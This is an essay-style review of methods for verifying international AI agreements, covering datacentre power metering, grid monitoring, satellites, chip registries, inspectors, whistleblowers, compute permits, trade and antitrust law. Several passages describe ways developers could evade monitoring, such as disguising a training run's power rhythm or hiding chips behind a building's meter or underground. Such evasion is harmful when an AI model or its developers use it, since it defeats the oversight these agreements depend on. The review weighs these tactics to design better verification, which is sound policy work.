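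Suppose a company truthfully reports that a data centre used 56 gigawatt-hours in a year and emitted 19,000 tonnes. The same electricity could train a model to design medicines, train one to break into computer networks, or answer users' questions. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think an inspector could estimate from a site's energy use roughly how many operations its chips performed, but perhaps only accurately enough to catch large violations. The estimate would not show the training data, the model's purpose or whether anyone ran safety tests. An annual report may also arrive months after a training run has finished.

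An annual total leaves out the second-by-second changes in power use, which can reveal more about what the chips are doing.

### Metering electricity

When a developer trains a large model in the usual way, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls. Chips that answer users' questions don't share this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. Its software recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

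They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only varying the amount of work in each step enormously worked against the software for short periods, hiding up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, a developer using this trick needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. However, all the power readings were simulated, and other workloads with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

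The same meter could supply both the annual total for an emissions report and the rapid readings for a check on training. A company might accept the meter for emissions reporting and still refuse to share the rapid readings. But an emissions standard that put tamper-proof meters in data centres would make a later agreement on training quicker to set up.

A meter helps only at a site that inspectors know about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether grid data could reveal undeclared chips, including those used in a training run spread over hundreds of small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt frontier AI, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would exempt clusters smaller than 16 H100s from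 registration. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes.

Few businesses have such constant demand. Parshall cites measurements of 796 buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, and only six had comparably flat demand. If that share held for all the roughly 492,000 American buildings that use this much power, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, has already done similar work. It used grid data to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and reduced the annual theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that these sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

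A developer could hide its chips better by putting them in a factory or hospital, behind the site's electricity meter. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios inspectors would need to make roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes. At an assumed $10,000 a visit, this would cost $300 million, or 0.6% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing for 2026. The estimate leaves out sites that generate their own power. The method also relies on utilities, so it would work better against a company than against a government running its own secret programme.

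### Satellites and chip registries

Satellites can search for data centres without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) relies on one analysis in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, but one with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Thermal images could reveal a disguised building by its heat, though Wasil and colleagues note that a government could put the chips underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

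A registry would track chips from the factory onwards. Because so few companies make advanced chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new one. Chips already sold would be harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unexplained after further work. They conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A registry would be more dependable for checking compute access, because both the supplier and the recipient would want their chips listed.

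### Chip records, inspectors and insiders

Checking a release standard requires information about the model itself, which developers guard closely. Harack and colleagues describe a way to run the checks without exposing that information. The developer's hardware produces a short code that works like a fingerprint of the model and its data. The developer later submits the model to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together. The code confirms that it is the same model, the centre's computers run the agreed tests, and only the result leaves the building.

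Some chips, including the H100, already have security features that could support verification. New features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, and a rival might suspect the manufacturer of hiding something in them. Harack and colleagues think separate devices attached to network cables might take as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

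Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for verification technology until it is ready. A limited trial may come soon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. But these evaluators would be there at Anthropic's invitation, and a treaty would need inspectors whom the company could not send away.

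Whistleblowing requires less technology than other ways of detecting violations. According to Wasil and colleagues, an American reward programme paid $83 million to three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a run spread over tens of thousands of small sites would require so many technicians that the organisers could never be sure that all of them would keep quiet. If each insider had a 1% chance of talking, a project with 20 insiders would have an 18% chance of exposure, and one with 200 would have an 87% chance. Real insiders may be less likely to talk, out of loyalty or fear, so MIRI's draft treaty includes protection and asylum for people who report violations.

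| Method | Most useful for checking | How far people have tested it | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power meters | Emissions; undeclared training | On simulated data | Fitting meters to existing sites |
| Grid records | Emissions; undeclared sites | Utilities have found hidden loads of similar size | Little where smart meters exist |
| Satellites | Undeclared sites | Reliable above 10 megawatts in one analysis | None |
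| Chip registry | Access; undeclared sites | Researchers know who owns most chips | Agreement among a few manufacturers and governments |
| Network devices | Release | Not yet at scale | Months to years |
| On-chip records | Release | Basic security features are on sale | Several years for new features |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | All three | Long use in other fields | Little |

### How much certainty is enough

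No method has to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's example, inspectors needed only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. Three independent methods, each with a 15% chance of catching one, would together reach 39%. In practice, the methods might not be independent, since a government that could silence its engineers could probably also falsify its utility records.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* finds that an agreement would hold as long as a country that broke it had less than a 74% chance of winning the race, which is a similarly modest requirement. The paper's assumptions include at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without an agreement.

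Governments may still insist on much more. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat any imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement could not be verified.

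### Who would measure, decide and penalise

Some authors would adapt tools from climate policy. In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, by the researcher Joel Christoph. The article describes how a regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auction permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. If a run normally needed 100 permits, a developer with good safeguards might need 80 and a careless one 150. At a hypothetical price of $1 million a permit, the careful developer would pay $70 million less than the careless one.

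Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties. If the careless developer had a 10% chance of being caught hiding its whole run, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable, even before counting the value of getting ahead. Christoph acknowledges that developers might also split a run into pieces below the threshold. Because the permits cover computing rather than carbon, a run powered by coal would need as many permits as the same run powered by hydropower.

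In the earlier contest between two rivals, each buys 25 units of compute without a cap and ends with 25. If an auction limits them to 15 units each, they bid up the permit price until each spends 15 on compute and 10 on permits, and each still ends with 25. The regulator collects the 20 they save on compute. Christoph would use this revenue to pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them. It could also pay for wider access to finished models, which would not add competitors. But the rivals would have no financial reason to volunteer for an auction, since they would end with 25 either way. If they received their permits free, they would end with 35 each.

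*People, Planet, Progress*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, proposes a more conventional approach in which governments would list the emissions of AI computing in their national climate plans. The Global Stocktake, the UN's review of progress under the Paris Agreement, would then include them. This would replace voluntary and unaudited reports with a common public record. But the Stocktake takes place only every five years. If AI computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would increase nearly 400-fold between reviews.

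A separate body could work faster. Hernandez, in *What the Paris Agreement teaches us about governing AI’s carbon footprint*, proposes a Compute Emissions Transparency Authority to track, verify and disclose emissions from large AI infrastructure. Hernandez helped shape Brazil's law on carbon capture and also wants the authority to promote the technology. The proposal does not cover how the authority would get into a data centre that refused it entry.

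Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. The agreement has no climate element.

| Design | Who measures | Who decides | Who penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable compute permits | Auditors and independent evaluators | A regulator | The regulator |
| AI in national climate plans | Governments, using companies' data | Each government for itself | Nobody |
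| Compute Emissions Transparency Authority | The authority | Member countries | Not specified |
| Monitored training runs | Laboratories and cloud companies keep records; a joint secretariat compares them | The two governments agree in advance what counts as a breach | The two governments |

A working regime would probably have to combine these arrangements. An emissions body could publish energy figures, but governments are unlikely to let it judge whether a model is safe or decide who loses access to chips.

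### Secrets, armies and laxer countries

Any monitoring that reassures a rival also gives it information. Daley warns that even narrow records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A government that fears spying shares less. Its rival then becomes less certain of compliance and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. One answer is the neutral data centre, where inspectors would learn only whether a model had passed. Daley considers such safeguards unproven against a determined state. Emissions reports are less sensitive, and a regulator could hold the detailed readings and publish only totals.

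Military exemptions are harder to accommodate. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a country should be if a perfect verification system covers only 80% of its rival's hardware. A fifth of China's computing power at the end of 2025 would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents. By Parshall's estimate, 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years, so 400,000 could do it in about five weeks. An exemption would therefore need its own limit. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI hardware away from secret weapons sites, so that inspectors could count the chips without seeing anything else.

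*People, Planet, Progress* warns that if only a few countries required disclosure or efficient data centres, companies that disliked the rules would train their models elsewhere. One remedy is to regulate models by where they are sold instead of where they are trained, as the EU's AI Act does. Another is to sell chips only to buyers who accept inspection in any country where they install them. Both work best while there are few large markets and few chipmakers, and neither would stop a developer that trained a model only for its own government.

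### Penalties and trade law

Much of the research on verification doesn't cover what happens after inspectors find a violation, a limitation Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge in their own study. Daley suggests graduated consequences, from closer inspection to loss of access to the other side's market. These consequences would have to come quickly, because the offender could copy a finished model and keep it.

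A border charge is one possible penalty for breaking an emissions standard. The EU already makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, but the charge does not cover digital services. Extending it to AI would not persuade any developer to give up a race, since a price of $100 a tonne would add about 2% at most to the financial company's bill in the earlier example.

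A larger charge might change behaviour but would be harder to defend legally. World Trade Organization rules allow some environmental measures, especially if they treat domestic and foreign producers alike. A punitive tariff unrelated to a product's carbon content, like the one in Nordhaus's climate club, would look more like ordinary protectionism. AI also crosses borders mainly as a service, and in 1998 governments promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, a promise they have had to keep renewing. A domestic tax on all AI services would avoid some of these difficulties.

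Barring non-compliant models from the market suits a release standard and is a stronger sanction than a carbon charge, because losing Europe would cost an American developer far more. The threat is weaker between the United States and China, since OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their services out of China. Washington could withhold chips from China instead, and nobody has an equally powerful sanction against the United States. But Washington already withholds chips for other reasons, so it would have to offer to relax its controls in return for compliance.

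### Antitrust law

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Two months after the lawsuit, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

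The legal risk differs between the standards. Competitors regularly agree on technical methods, so a common way of counting emissions should be fairly safe. An agreement to limit output is much riskier, even if its purpose is environmental. Companies can also break competition law by agreeing to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that jointly chose an easy safety test could face a similar complaint.

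Companies could reduce the legal risk by each setting its own limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories individually commit not to pass certain common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A plaintiff could still argue that matching public promises amount to an agreement. A law requiring every developer to wait would be safer, because the companies would be obeying a government instead of making a deal. Such a law is among the principles Amodei proposed in November. But it would bind only developers within the government's reach, so the problem of foreign rivals would remain.

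### When models need less compute

Limits on compute become less effective as developers learn to train better models with fewer operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals that set compute thresholds. Two would prohibit only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, so they would have allowed these models, though the models might have needed a licence, which both proposals require above 10²⁵. The other two set their prohibitions at 10²⁵ and 10²⁴.

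The next day, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that Kaplan's figure was very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the statement covered most Claude models, not all, so the largest ones may have used more.

A smaller run is also easier to hide. Parshall's estimate of 20,000 H100s for 10²⁷ operations, scaled down in proportion, gives these figures for a run lasting two years:

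| Operations | H100s needed | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 20,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 2,000 | 3.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 200 | 0.3 megawatts |

Only the largest of these sites would exceed 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites can reliably detect them. But a cheater who took two years to finish a model would end up with an outdated one unless everyone else had paused.

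Parshall puts current algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold would have to fall tenfold every 2.1 years to keep covering the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates sixfold progress, which would require a tenfold cut every 15 months. An emissions cap on training would loosen in the same way. At the threefold rate, a run emitting about 700 tonnes three years from now could match one that emits 19,000 tonnes today. This would be good for the climate if total use didn't grow, but it would leave the race almost unrestrained.

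Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use it to test ideas, train models and run them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Someone with a few hundred hidden chips would therefore gain less from published research than a leading company. These points favour limiting the total number of chips a developer controls over limiting the compute used in each run, because the total also covers experiments and use.

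Negotiators could also limit something closer to capability. Pachocki's proposal uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, but it would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes later. Inspectors would also need access to the model to measure its loss, whereas they can read an electricity meter from outside.

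The remaining option is to slow the research itself. One estimate cited by Parshall is that algorithmic progress would be 50% a year under a treaty that did this, so a threshold would have to fall tenfold only every 5.7 years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including searches for covert projects and monitoring of organisations that do high-risk work. Many research ideas can be developed with few chips, so inspectors would have to rely more on watching and questioning people. Harack and colleagues doubt that oversight of people can be extended as widely as oversight of hardware, and scientists may resist it even where their governments agree.
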